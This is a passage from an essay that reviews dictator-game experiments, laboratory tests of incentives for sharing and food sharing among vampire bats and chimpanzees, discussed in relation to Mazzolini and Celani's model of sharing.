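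Since more than half of the dictators gave nothing even when the monitor could see their choices, Bolton and colleagues suspected that earlier studies disagreed because their written instructions differed. Forsythe and colleagues had told participants that the money was "provisionally allocated" to each pair, which might suggest that both players had a claim to it. But that phrase is probably not the whole explanation. Hoffman and colleagues described the dictator in another version of the game as a seller whose price the buyer had to accept, and gifts did not differ significantly from those in Forsythe and colleagues' experiment.

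Secrecy may reduce giving but doesn't eliminate it. A third of the dictators in the original double-blind experiment gave something, as did most of those in Cox and Sadiraj's equally secret game, which tripled any gift.

### Money that somebody earned

Dictators gave the least when they were anonymous and had earned the money. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) had dictators take an exam to earn the money they would divide. When the dictators were also completely anonymous, 95 per cent kept everything. In an earlier study, *Mental Accounting and Other-Regarding Behavior*, Cherry had classed 76 per cent of dictators as self-interested when they had earned the money, compared with 26 per cent when the experimenter had provided it.

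One interpretation is that people are generous with windfalls but selfish with their own money. Oxoby and Spraggon (2004), in *Yours, Mine, and Ours*, tested this with 168 pairs of students by letting some recipients earn the money. In some pairs the dictator took a 20-question exam drawn from graduate admissions tests, in others the recipient did, and in the rest nobody did. A score of up to 8 earned $10 to divide, 9 to 14 earned $20, and anything higher earned $40. When there was no exam, the experimenters chose one of these amounts.

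All the dictators who had earned the money themselves gave nothing. The others behaved very differently.

| Sum to divide | Gave nothing, windfall | Gave nothing, recipient earned it | Gave more than half, recipient earned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 35% | 38% | 13% |
| $20 | 26% | 3% | 31% |
| $40 | 11% | 0% | 63% |

No dictator gave away more than half of a windfall. But when a recipient had earned $40, dictators most often gave them $30. The recipient's work made no detectable difference to giving when the sum was $10, perhaps because someone could earn that much by guessing.

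A dictator with $40 could keep all of it no matter who had taken the exam, so own-payoff maximisation can't explain why one group kept everything and the other gave most of it away. The Fehr-Schmidt model can't explain the difference either, because it depends only on the final amounts. Both groups could have been following a rule that money belongs to whoever earned it. A dictator who keeps all of their own earnings may be selfish, or may think the recipient has no claim to them.

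When both players help earn the sum, giving returns to roughly its usual level. Sharma (2015), in *Gender and distributional preferences*, gave 238 students in Delhi a logic test that paid 400 rupees to those in the top half of their room and 200 to the rest. Sharma then paired students from different rooms and pooled each pair's earnings. Everyone decided how to divide their pair's total, and a coin toss determined which room's decisions counted.

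The students kept 71 per cent of the total on average, so they gave away about as much as dictators usually give from windfalls. Twenty-nine per cent kept everything and another 29 per cent kept exactly half. Students who had earned 200 rupees kept 72 per cent when their partner had earned the same, but only 60 per cent when their partner had earned 400. The students in these unequal pairs had earned only a third of the total, but they respected their partner's larger contribution to some extent. Students who had earned 400 with a partner who had earned 200 kept 79 per cent, which was closer to the two thirds they had contributed. In every type of pair, students kept a larger share on average than they had contributed.

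### Letting dictators take

When dictators can only give, their most selfish option is to give nothing. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) let some dictators take money from the recipient as well. In the basic version, both players had $5 and the dictator had another $5, any part of which they could give away. In a second version, the dictator could also take $1 from the recipient, and in a third, up to $5. In a fourth, the players earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour. Dictators got $10 and recipients $5, and the dictator could again take up to $5.

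| Dictator's options | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer to recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The usual models of social preferences can't explain why the option to take a dollar halved the share of givers. A dictator who gives $1 in the basic version ends up with $9 and leaves the recipient with $6. They must prefer this to the $10 and $5 that would result from giving nothing. Taking a dollar would produce $11 and $4, which is even more unequal. In models of inequality aversion, someone who wants to give in the basic version should therefore give just as much when they can also take.

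List suggests that the available options affect what people think is expected of them. If dictators can only give, giving nothing is the greediest choice, but if they can also take, it looks moderate. Nicholas Bardsley found a similar effect in an earlier experiment where dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two.

Giving almost disappeared in List's last two versions, but many dictators still did not maximise their own payoffs, which would have meant taking $5. At least half of the dictators dividing windfalls took less. When the players had earned their money, 66 per cent of dictators neither gave nor took anything. This version had the fewest givers, but its dictators left the recipient more than dictators who could take the same amount from a windfall.

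A different experiment, often called the taking game, gives the recipient the whole sum at the start and lets the dictator take any part of it. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024), a meta-analysis of 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions, found that dictators left the recipient about 35.5 per cent of the sum in this game, compared with 27.5 per cent in the giving version. Framing the whole game as taking therefore makes people more generous, even though adding an option to take to the giving version makes them less generous.

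These results are compatible because one change affects who starts with the money and the other affects which outcomes are possible. Suppose there is $10 to divide. Whether the dictator or the recipient starts with it, the dictator can end up with anything from nothing to $10. To finish with all $10, the dictator does nothing in the giving version but has to take the recipient's money in the taking version, and many people think taking is worse than failing to give. List's extra option leaves ownership unchanged and adds a more selfish outcome, which makes keeping one's own money look better by comparison.

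The taking frame has a modest effect, and Flage notes that 16 of the studies found no significant difference, often because they were too small to detect one. But in an experiment by Oleg Korenok and colleagues that Flage describes, most dictators preferred the giving game to a taking game with the same possible payoffs, and they were willing to give up a substantial part of their money to avoid taking.

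### Paying to leave

People may also share because someone expects them to. In 2006 Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes tested this by giving dictators the option to leave a $10 game. A dictator who left got $9, and the recipient got nothing and never learned there had been a game. About a third of dictators left.

Leaving is a strange choice for anyone who cares only about final amounts. A selfish dictator could have stayed and kept $10, and one who was content with $9 could have stayed and given the recipient the other dollar. Dana and colleagues also ran a version in which recipients would never learn about the game even if the dictator played it. Almost nobody paid to leave this version, which suggests that dictators who left the first one were paying to avoid disappointing someone.

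Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2006), in *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences*, measured how much sharing falls when dictators can opt out. They asked 94 dictators to make several decisions, one of which would count. In the first, everyone had to play a $10 game, and 74 per cent shared. In the second, they could play again or take $10 and leave the recipient unaware of the game. This time 30 per cent shared, and the average gift fell from 27 to 12 per cent of the $10. Forty-one per cent of the dictators shared when they had to play but opted out when they could.

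In half of the sessions, recipients in a game would learn who their dictator was. When dictators had to play, 81 per cent of these identifiable dictators shared, compared with 67 per cent of the anonymous ones, though average gifts did not differ significantly. When dictators could leave, 25 per cent of the identifiable ones shared, compared with 35 per cent of the anonymous ones. Many anonymous dictators opted out, so wanting to look good to a recipient who can identify them can't be the only reason people give reluctantly.

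Lazear and colleagues then raised the sum in the game while still paying $10 for leaving. More people chose to play as the sum grew, but among those who had shared and then opted out, the least generous returned first, presumably because they would give away less by playing.

One weakness of this design is that the same people made all the decisions in order, so some may have felt they had already done their share. A 2011 revision, *Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences*, compared separate groups of students. Average gifts fell from €1.87 to €0.58 in Barcelona and from $2.00 to $1.21 in Berkeley when students had the option to leave. The paper estimated that about a third of people share willingly, a third share only when they can't avoid it, and a third don't share.

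The willing sharers are exceptions to the keep-everything prediction. When dictators had to accept a smaller sum to play, few played, but those who did gave away more on average than dictators in standard games. Someone maximising only their own payoff would have refused to play.

### Choosing not to know

A dictator who can't leave may still be able to avoid learning how their choice affects the recipient. In an experiment published in 2007, Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang had dictators choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When dictators knew that the recipient would get $1 if they took $6 and $5 if they took $5, 74 per cent took $5.

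Other dictators knew only that there was an even chance that the recipient's two payoffs were swapped. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 per cent did not. Among dictators whose payoffs conflicted with the recipient's, only 38 per cent took $5.

Ignorance is a good excuse in this game because, for a dictator who hasn't looked, either choice gives the recipient $3 on average, so taking the extra dollar does no expected harm. A purely selfish dictator also has no reason to look, so a single decision not to click doesn't reveal a guilty conscience. Comparing the groups does provide evidence of one, since far more people would have taken $5 if they had known the consequences from the start.

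In *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, Molho and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 7,978 people, about 400 in each country. They wanted to compare guilt, which people can feel in private, with shame, which depends on what others think. Each participant chose between a selfish and a more generous division of money with a stranger. One group could avoid learning how their choice affected the stranger. A second group received this information and chose in private. A third also received it, but knew that all participants would be able to see their choice online.

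People who received the information chose the generous division more often than those who could avoid it. The difference was larger among people who had said in a questionnaire that they would feel more guilt than shame after offences such as lying or damaging property, but it was no larger in countries where people were more prone to guilt. Publishing the choices had a negligible effect, even among people prone to shame.

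This is much better evidence than the early anonymity experiments, with their few dozen students from one university. But it doesn't directly contradict Hoffman and colleagues, because Molho's team recorded even the private choices alongside each person's questionnaire answers. The experiment compares being seen by researchers with being seen by researchers and strangers, whereas the double-blind procedure removed the researchers as observers.

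The audiences also differed in how much they mattered to the dictator. In *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, a briefing on the study, Molho notes that the observers were anonymous strangers, and that people who can track someone's reputation and act on it might have a much stronger effect. The audience in Andreoni and Bernheim's image experiment was a room full of fellow students. An experimenter who might invite a student back also matters more to that student than a stranger on a website does. The briefing cites an earlier meta-analysis that found a small positive association between being observed and generosity.

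Being watched probably has a small effect on giving on average, and a larger one when the observers matter to the dictator. Removing observers probably won't reduce gifts to zero, because many people respond to knowing they are harming someone even when they choose in private.

### People who didn't know they were in an experiment

Participants in a laboratory know that a researcher has given them money and asked whether they would like to share it, however well the experimenters hide individual choices. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013) avoided this in *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving*. At bus stops in Las Vegas, an actor who claimed to be hurrying to the airport gave a waiting person $20 in casino chips while a second actor, playing another stranger, was nearby. In one version the first actor just handed over the chips, and in another he also said the person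 could split them with the stranger.

Nobody in either version gave the stranger anything. This was the closest any of these experiments came to the keep-everything prediction, and it required neither elaborate secrecy nor earned money. In a third version, people knew they were in an experiment, and their giving was similar to that of dictators in the laboratory. The difference suggests that much laboratory giving is a response to being asked to divide money in a study. But sharing at the bus stop also meant approaching a stranger who had no reason to expect anything, which some people may have found awkward.

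Studies using misdirected letters found much more generosity. Axel Franzen and Sonja Pointner (2013) had people play a double-blind dictator game, then sent them letters containing cash that seemed to have reached the wrong address. The letters came weeks after the game in one study and two years after it in another. People who had given something in the game returned the letters more often than those who had given nothing. Jan Stoop (2014) also used a misdelivered envelope of money as a dictator game, and found that people who didn't know they were in an experiment were as generous as those who did.

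In both kinds of field study, people could keep the money without apparent consequences, but the casino chips were a gift, whereas the money in the letters clearly belonged to someone else. Oxoby and Spraggon's dictators made a similar distinction when they kept all of their own earnings but gave away most of the $40 that a recipient had earned.

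## Laboratory tests of mechanisms meant to make sharing pay

Dictators in the secret, windfall and taking games earned nothing by being generous. Other experimenters have changed the rules so that generosity might pay, for example by adding a fine for selfishness or a chance to win a better partner. Because people may share for reasons other than money, we need to know both whether they shared more under the new rules and whether sharing earned them more.

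### Fines from an onlooker

In *Third-party punishment and social norms*, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004) added an onlooker to the dictator game. Sixty-six students in Zurich played once, in groups of three. The dictator had 100 points and could give away up to 50 in steps of ten. The onlooker had 50 points and could spend them on fines, and each point spent took three from the dictator. Onlookers decided how much to spend in response to each possible gift before they learned what the dictator had done.

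An onlooker who cared only about their own payoff would never pay to fine a dictator, but about 60 per cent of onlookers did so at each level of giving below half. Dictators who gave nothing could expect to lose 42 points, which left them with 58, still more than the 50 they would have had after an even split. Giving nothing was a large gamble, though, because about 40 per cent of onlookers imposed no fine and the rest took roughly 70 points on average. A dictator who disliked risk might have preferred to give half.

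Dictators gave 24.5 points on average, about as much as in ordinary dictator games. The threat of a fine therefore doesn't seem to have raised giving much, although Fehr and Fischbacher compared their results with other people's experiments. Recipients predicted that keeping ten more points would add 9.9 points to a dictator's fines. If dictators expected the same, they had almost no financial reason to prefer one gift to another.

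In another experiment, 92 students played in pairs. Recipients could fine their own dictator in one condition and another pair's dictator in the other. Fehr and Fischbacher arranged the groups so that two recipients could never fine each other's dictators, which ruled out an exchange of favours. The table compares the average fine with the extra money a dictator kept.

| Who imposed the fine | Average fine for each extra 10 points kept | Dictator's net gain |
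|---|---|---|
| Onlooker, first experiment | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Onlooker, second experiment | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Recipient, second experiment | 13.6 | −3.6 |

Only the recipients' fines were large enough to make an even split the most profitable choice. When onlookers imposed the fines in the second experiment, dictators would have earned the most by giving 10 points out of 100. A selfish dictator had a reason to share only because recipients were willing to lose money to punish selfishness, as responders do when they refuse low offers in the ultimatum game.

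Fehr and Fischbacher also added an onlooker, who could fine the players, to a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players had 10 points and could keep them or pass them to the other, who would receive 30. A player who kept the points while the other passed theirs gained 10 by doing so but was fined 10.05 on average, which roughly cancelled the gain. When both players kept their points, the average fine was 1.75, far less than the 10 points either would have lost by being the only one to pass. Fines of this size might help to sustain cooperation, but they would not give a selfish player a reason to start cooperating.

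Onlookers may also prefer to help the recipient. When Sebastian Lotz and colleagues (2011) let them compensate the recipient, fine the dictator or do both, about 40 per cent did both, 32 per cent only compensated and 6 per cent only fined. Compensation makes the outcome fairer but gives the dictator no reason to share.

The threat of punishment also varies between societies. Henrich and Henrich, in *Fairness Without Punishment*, found that villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji were much less willing to punish than students at Emory University in Atlanta, both as onlookers and as recipients in an ultimatum game. Most of the villagers accepted offers of zero.

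### Competing for partners

Generosity can also be profitable if it attracts a valuable partner. Barclay and Willer (2007) tested this in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*. As *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* describes the experiment, two people played a game in which each could donate $0 to $10, and the experimenters doubled the donations. A newcomer then joined one of them for another game. In one version, the newcomer chose which person to join. In the other two, the partner was assigned at random, and the newcomer knew what both people had donated in only one of these.

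People donated more when a newcomer could choose one of them as a partner than when the newcomer only knew about the donations. Karolina Sylwester and Gilbert Roberts (2010) found a similar effect, and reported that generous players gained more from later partnerships than their generosity had cost them.

How much a player should give depends on how much winning the partner is worth. If it is worth $10, giving away another dollar pays when it raises the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. If it is worth only $4, the chance has to rise by more than 25 points. This calculation doesn't favour giving exactly half, because each player only has to look better than the rival.

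A later experiment, *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners in an experimental game* (2022), did not find the extra generosity. People who could intervene in other players' games spent about as much whether others could only watch or could also choose them as partners. The researchers suggest this was because the prize was less certain. In the two earlier experiments, the winner received new money at the start of the next game. In this one, the winner became the second player in a trust game and got nothing if the first player sent nothing. This possible explanation fits the calculation above, but it hasn't been tested, and the experiments differed in other ways.

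### Not knowing which role you will have

In theory, people who dislike risk have a selfish reason to favour an even split if they might end up in either role. Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, tested this with 167 students at the University of Mannheim. They divided 12 units, and each unit given away was worth half a unit to the recipient. Equal payoffs required a gift of 8, which left each player with 4.

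Some students played an ordinary dictator game. Others chose how much to give before a fair draw decided whether they would be the dictator or the recipient, and their choice determined their pay in either role. Another student received the amount for the other role. All the students also faced the same gamble alone, where nobody received the other amount, so only their attitude to risk could affect that choice.

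Sharing was expensive in this experiment. Someone who gives x units and has an equal chance of either role can expect

½(12 − x) + ½(x/2) = 6 − x/4.

Equal payoffs lower the average from 6 to 4, so a player who cares only about their average payoff should still give nothing. A player with the square-root values used earlier should give 4.

| Version | Average gift | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
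| Ordinary dictator game | 1.61 | 0.76 | 2.37 |
| Role unknown, nobody else affected | 3.07 | 2.72 | 3.69 |
| Role unknown, another person affected | 3.48 | 2.81 | 5.00 |

Students gave about twice as much when they didn't know whether they would be the dictator or the recipient. Most of that amount looks like insurance against being the recipient, since they chose nearly as much when nobody else could benefit. When the choice affected another person, 14 per cent chose equal payoffs and 28 per cent gave nothing.

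The men made much the same choices whether or not another person was affected, but the women gave significantly more when someone else was affected. Only 40 women made the choice that affected another person, so this difference is less certain than the overall effect of not knowing one's role. In the published article, Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), the same author, concludes more generally that many people wanted equality for its own sake as well as for insurance.

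The experimenter carried out each student's choice after the draw, so the results don't show that a winner would keep a promise to share.

### Sharing when luck varies

Farmers with variable harvests can gain by insuring one another, and the same should be true of hunters. In an experiment reported in *Risk and the Evolution of Human Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2012), people foraged in a virtual world with two patches. One patch's yield was high on average but varied a lot, and the other's was low but steady. *Risk & Sharing*, a blog post about the experiment, compares the choice between them to hunting or gathering. Players could give one another food, but no one had to repay a gift.

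Players hardly ever shared after using the steady patch, but sharing rose sharply over time among those who used the variable patch. The theory of repeated sharing predicts this pattern. But players chose where to forage, so some may have taken the risk because they already had a partner who shared. The variable patch also yielded more on average, and players who succeeded there had more to give.

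Sharing might also be a response to the threat of theft, since people can lose less by giving food away than by fighting over it. In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) let players try to take resources from others, who could resist at a loss to both sides. Many players began by taking but gradually moved to voluntary, reciprocal giving, even though the instructions had not suggested it and mutual selfishness can be an equilibrium in repeated games.

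*Indirect Reciprocity, Resource Sharing, and Environmental Risk* reports field experiments in Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, in which people who faced individual risks gave to those in need. When they could see how others had behaved, they gave more to those who had cooperated. They also shared when nobody could build a reputation, which suggests that people don't share only to get something back. The researchers connect this sharing with local norms and a preference for following rules.

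### Keeping a partner in the game

The Risk Pooling Game, in which a gift can keep a partner able to give later, may be the experiment on people closest to Mazzolini and Celani's model. Cronk, Aktipis and colleagues ran it with 198 students at Rutgers University for *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game* (2019). Each player had a stock of resources, loosely modelled on a herd of livestock, that grew or shrank with use and luck. Players earned money by harvesting from their stock and could ask an anonymous partner for help. Anyone whose stock stayed below a threshold for three periods in a row dropped out and could no longer harvest, ask or give.

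Cronk and colleagues had most players first read about a real system of mutual help. Some read about *osotua*, a relationship in which Maasai herders give livestock to a partner in need without creating a debt, and others read about ranchers in Nevada who share hay. The control group read nothing. On average, the readers gave 0.65 standard deviations more than the control group. They also agreed to more requests and were more willing to give again before their partner had repaid an earlier gift.

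An earlier computer simulation of herders led the researchers to expect that shared knowledge would matter. When both partners gave according to need, 30 per cent survived for 50 years, compared with 25 per cent when both kept track of debts. When only one gave according to need, that partner's survival rate was 23 per cent, and the rate for the partner who kept track of debts was 29.5 per cent. Each herder does best by following the same rule as their partner, so it helps if both know which rule to expect.

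However, readers did not stay in the game longer than the control group. More than half of the players survived all 80 periods, which left little room for improvement. Cronk and colleagues also changed what people knew, not whether a gift could keep a partner active, so the experiment can't show how much players would give to keep one. The players also had separate stocks, so losing a partner didn't cut off their own supply, as it can in Mazzolini and Celani's model.

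### When equal shares weaken the incentive to work

Sharing can also affect how hard people try to earn. If three people divide their earnings equally, someone who earns another $3 keeps only $1 of it. A selfish person will therefore stop working once they would rather go without that $1 than make the effort needed to earn the $3.

Equal shares are even less suitable when people differ in ability. Suppose two people divide their combined output in fixed proportions, and one produces a units for each unit of effort while the other produces b. If effort e costs a person e²/2, the first person's share should be

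a²/(a² + b²)

to make total output, minus the cost of effort, as large as possible. This is one half only if the two are equally productive. If the first is twice as productive as the second, their share should be 80 per cent. With a = 2 and b = 1, the pair produce 2.5 units under equal shares and 3.4 under an 80–20 split. They would produce 5 if each kept what they made.

*Preferences for and Productivity Consequences of Different Fairness Paradigms of Income Distribution* (Siebert and Childs, 2024) reports an experiment on these incentives with 114 students at the University of Saskatchewan. In each of ten rounds, groups of three spent 100 seconds replacing letters with codes. One member then proposed how to divide the group's money, another could reject the proposal and leave everyone with nothing for that round, and the third had no say. Some groups earned their money from this task while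 others received a fixed sum, and roles were assigned either by performance or by chance.

When both money and roles depended on performance, groups produced significantly less in the round after an equal division. Output was highest after tournament-style divisions, which gave the best performer more than a proportional share. But people often rejected both equal and tournament-style divisions. In groups that earned their money but got their roles by chance, they rejected nearly a third of equal divisions. Nobody in any group rejected a division proportional to work. After allowing for the income lost to rejections, proportional pay brought in the most money in every version except the one where neither money nor roles were earned.

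The proposers chose these divisions themselves, so groups that divided equally may have differed in other ways from groups that did not. Siebert and Childs adjusted for several such differences, including age and sex, but assigning the rules at random would have provided stronger evidence.

Freeman, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers*, did assign them at random and got a very different result. At Zhejiang University in China, 248 students used a mouse to move sliders to the middle of a scale, first alone and then in pairs. The pairs either split their earnings equally, were paid individually for each slider, or gave all their earnings to the better performer. Pairs that split equally produced considerably more than winner-take-all pairs, and at least as much as those paid individually.

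The less able member of each pair was mainly responsible for the high output under equal sharing. Freeman and colleagues attribute this to guilt, since a slower worker would otherwise be relying partly on a faster partner's effort. Each student knew how well the other had done alone and could see both scores while they worked, which made it easy to feel guilty.

Siebert and Childs's groups had three members, and the one with no say received no information about performance or the proposed division. Each member also kept a smaller fraction of any extra earnings than a member of an equal-sharing pair. The tasks may also matter, since Freeman and colleagues note that some studies have found that pay has little effect on performance in slider tasks. If that was true here, equal sharing could not have reduced effort much by weakening the incentive to work. Although equal sharing did well in their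 experiment, most students chose individual pay when they could change the rule.

### Feeding a worker and rewarding work

In these effort experiments, a badly paid student could work just as well in the next round as a well-paid one. The experiments therefore test whether equal shares make people less willing to work, but not whether a share can make them more able to. Mazzolini and Celani's model includes the effect on ability but not the effect on willingness, because gathering takes no effort and a healthy player never decides against it.

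These two effects of sharing oppose each other when work is tiring and can't be done on an empty stomach. Suppose a partner can gather 10 units of food only after eating 5, and the effort is as bad for them as losing 6. If they have to hand over half of what they find, they gain only 5 units from the work, so a partner who considers only that trip will stay at home. If they can keep 7 units, they will go, and the player who fed them gets 3.

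The meal beforehand is the generous act that makes the gathering trip possible, and the claim on half the food afterwards works like a tax on the trip. A selfish player might therefore do best to feed a partner well and then let them keep most of what they gather. The meal can also weaken the partner's incentive to work if they expect to eat whether or not they go, because hunger would otherwise be a reason to gather food.

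Experiments with people have tested fines, competition for partners, uncertainty about roles, and insurance against bad luck. There seems to be no published experiment with people in which the division determines whether the recipient can earn in the next round, although one may exist. Glass's readable strategies are also largely untested with human players, because a language model made the decisions in that tournament. Models in which generous groups have more offspring need many generations, so a laboratory session with people is too short to test them.

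In a fairly simple direct test of Mazzolini and Celani's model, chance would pick one of two people each round to collect $10 and either keep it all or split it evenly. A recipient who got less than $5 would be unable to collect in the next round, and the game would end if chance picked that person. In a control version, chance alone would decide whether the recipient could collect. People who maximise their own payoff could sustain sharing in the first version only if the chance of another round was above two thirds, and could never sustain it in the control. Adding a tedious task before each collection would show how much of the benefit disappears when people have to work for money they will share.

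## Food sharing among vampire bats, chimpanzees and foraging peoples

Some animals and people face a choice much like the one in Mazzolini and Celani's game. A vampire bat that finds no food may starve unless a roost-mate feeds it, and a herding family that loses too many cattle can no longer live off its herd. In both cases, a gift can keep the recipient able to help the giver later.

### What a failed night costs a bat

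Common vampire bats drink only blood and usually come home with either a large meal or nothing. The blog post *foraging vampire bats can expect big meals or none at all* (2015) reports that about 7 per cent of 340 adults and 33 per cent of 258 younger bats failed to feed on a given night. Mazzolini and Celani cite a failure rate of 18 per cent, which averages the two groups and so overstates the risk for an adult.

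Vampire bats don't put on fat as other mammals do, so a bat can't save a large meal for later. *Reciprocal Altruism Between Male Vampire Bats* (DeNault and McFarlane, 1995) reports that a bat can starve after 48 to 72 hours without food. Survival depends heavily on where in that range the limit falls. If adults failed to feed on a random 7 per cent of nights and got no help, about 80 per cent would starve within a year if two failed nights in a row were fatal, compared with about 11 per cent if it took three.

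A vampire bat can save a hungry roost-mate by regurgitating blood. Gerald Wilkinson, whose 1984 paper in *Nature* made this behaviour famous, found that a bat loses weight quickly after a meal and then increasingly slowly. The same amount of blood therefore adds more survival time for a hungry bat than for a full one. Suppose a bat's reserve halves every 12 hours and the bat dies when one unit is left. A bat with 16 units can last 48 hours, and one with 2 units can last 12. If the first gives the second 2 units, the donor loses about 2 hours and the recipient gains 12.

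Bats are therefore an imperfect test of Mazzolini and Celani's model, in which a gift benefits the giver only by keeping the partner able to gather. A bat's gift might also benefit the giver as insurance, because blood is worth more to whichever bat is hungry. Bats also depend on each other less than the model's players do. When the players take equal turns, each relies on the other for half of its meals. An adult bat that fails to feed on 7 per cent of nights needs help only about 25 times a year, and it may have several roost-mates to turn to.

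With failures this rare, the rule that Whitlock and colleagues derived for animals with short memories would require a gift's benefit to be more than 15 times the giver's loss. If unrelated bats feed each other because they expect repayment, they probably remember their partners for much longer than one night.

### Who feeds whom

*Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013) summarises Wilkinson's observations of wild bats in Costa Rica. Of 110 donations, 70 per cent were from mothers to their pups. Wilkinson knew the kinship and roosting habits of the bats in 21 of the others. Sixteen of these were between close relatives and only one was between unrelated bats. In all 21, the two bats roosted together more than 60 per cent of the time.

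Wilkinson then put nine bats from two places in a cage. Only one pair was related. Each night, one bat went without food and then rejoined the others, which had eaten. In 12 of the 13 donations, the donor came from the same place as the hungry bat. On six occasions, a hungry bat could have received food from an unrelated bat that it had fed earlier, and on four of them it did. These are small numbers, and Wilkinson remarked on "just how little data there really is" in an interview with Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Wilkinson 1984*.

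*Food sharing in vampire bats*, which Carter and Wilkinson also published in 2013, describes a larger experiment that lasted two years and produced 204 donations. The bats had lived together for years, so differences in familiarity could not explain their choices. How much one bat gave another depended mainly on how much the other gave in return. Kinship did not predict donations once the researchers accounted for food received and grooming, and 64 per cent of the pairs that shared food were unrelated.

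A hungry bat typically received food from about four others. The amount each donor gave was only weakly related to what it had most recently received from that bat, but giving and receiving balanced much more clearly over the whole two years.

Kinship may matter more in the wild because relatives tend to roost together and so have more chance to bond. Wilkinson also suggested to Sridhar that the captive bats included fewer close relatives because they came from several places. Danger may also make bats favour their relatives. Carter, Wilkinson and Page (2017), in *Food-sharing vampire bats are more nepotistic under conditions of perceived risk*, put hungry bats in a lit cage on the floor, so that donors had to leave the safety of the dark to feed them. Donors gave less often and in smaller amounts, and a larger share of the food went to kin.

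Feeding unrelated bats can still bring a return. Carter and Wilkinson (2015), in *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats*, fasted 14 females and prevented some of their past donors from feeding them. The females received less food than when the researchers kept away a different bat, so the remaining donors did not fully make up for the loss. Females that had fed more unrelated bats in earlier years had more donors and received more food, so having several partners seems to protect a bat against losing one.

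### How strangers start to share

*Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats* (Carter, Farine and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on how these partnerships begin. The researchers caught 27 adult females at two distant sites in Panama, introduced bats from different sites in pairs or groups of four, and later put them all in one large cage. Over 15 months, they repeatedly kept a bat hungry for a day and then recorded which others groomed or fed it.

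Grooming takes some time but is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a meal. New grooming relationships formed in 78 per cent of the possible pairs of wild-caught adults, and new food sharing in only 16 per cent. Before one bat first fed another, the recipient had usually been grooming the donor more and more often. The grooming stopped increasing after the first meal. Carter and colleagues interpret this as "raising the stakes", which means risking a little on a new partner before risking more.

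Thirteen pairs of former strangers fed each other, more than the 4.6 expected if new donations had been random.

The link between grooming and feeding was stronger in the small cages, where every bat was close to every other. If bats groomed and fed each other more only because they happened to sit together, and not in response to what the other had done, the link should have weakened or disappeared there.

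More recent work suggests that a partnership depends on more than how two bats first interact. *Long-term cooperative relationships among vampire bats are not strongly predicted by their initial interactions* analysed video of 35 pairs of strangers in the six hours after they met, and found that their behaviour poorly predicted which pairs would later cooperate. *Forced proximity promotes the formation of enduring cooperative relationships in vampire bats* found that bats made to live close together formed relationships that outlasted the confinement.

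### Relatives, beggars and remembered favours

A bat may give food because the recipient is a relative, because refusing a begging bat is too much trouble, or because it remembers the recipient's past help. It may also give because a living partner is useful to it, regardless of what that partner has done before.

Begging explains little of the food sharing among captive bats. Carter and Wilkinson note that a bat can easily reject a beggar, and that donors started most of the feeding by approaching and grooming the hungry bat. Begging may matter more in the wild, or at least when food is short. Wilkinson told Sridhar that the hungry bats in the original experiment begged from others, whereas Carter's well-fed captive bats seemed to compete to feed a hungry one.

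Kinship could favour sharing even if bats can't recognise their relatives. In one model that Carter and Wilkinson discuss, feeding any roost-mate can be advantageous if average relatedness in the roost is above 0.05. Wilkinson's estimates for wild groups ranged from 0.03 to 0.11, which means many groups may meet this condition. But the model doesn't explain why bats are selective. Wild adults favour relatives over other bats they roost with equally often, and captive bats keep feeding the same partners year after year.

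Remembered exchange can explain why feeding is balanced within pairs, but the balance alone doesn't prove that exchange is the cause. Carter and Wilkinson define reciprocity as helping partners who help in return and withholding help from those who don't. Nobody has clearly shown that a bat stops feeding a partner that fails to repay. The 2015 experiment came close by preventing past donors from giving, but its main results concern how much food the hungry bats received, not whether they later punished the missing donors. Leimar and McNamara describe the wider debate about reciprocity in animals as unsettled and say biologists are increasingly considering other explanations.

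One of those explanations is that partners provide by-product benefits. Ripperger and Carter (2021, *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*) fitted wild bats with proximity sensors after 21 months in captivity. Females with strong bonds were more likely to meet while foraging. If such meetings help a bat find food, she could benefit from keeping a partner alive even if the partner never gave blood back.

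Mazzolini and Celani's players need to know only whether their partner is healthy, and don't have to remember anything. An experiment could test their explanation against remembered exchange by controlling a bat's recovery and its repayments independently. The experimenter would regularly feed some hungry bats later the same night, so they would recover whether or not a roost-mate fed them. Others would recover only if a roost-mate fed them. If donors feed partners to keep them able to gather, they should gradually stop feeding the first group, even if those bats had always repaid them. If donors respond only to past favours, the extra meal should make no difference.

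Some animals may not respond to need at all. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys?* describes 278 sessions in which a monkey could let its neighbour take food through a wire mesh. Monkeys did not let more food through when they had just seen the neighbour go unfed. However, a capuchin that misses a snack is in no danger, unlike a bat that misses a second meal.

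### Chimpanzees and the size of the catch

Christophe and Hedwige Boesch studied how chimpanzees hunt in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast. Mazzolini and Celani cite the Boesches' 1989 paper for the finding that chimpanzees share more generously after catching an adult colobus monkey than after catching an infant. This fits the model's lower limit on the amount of food.

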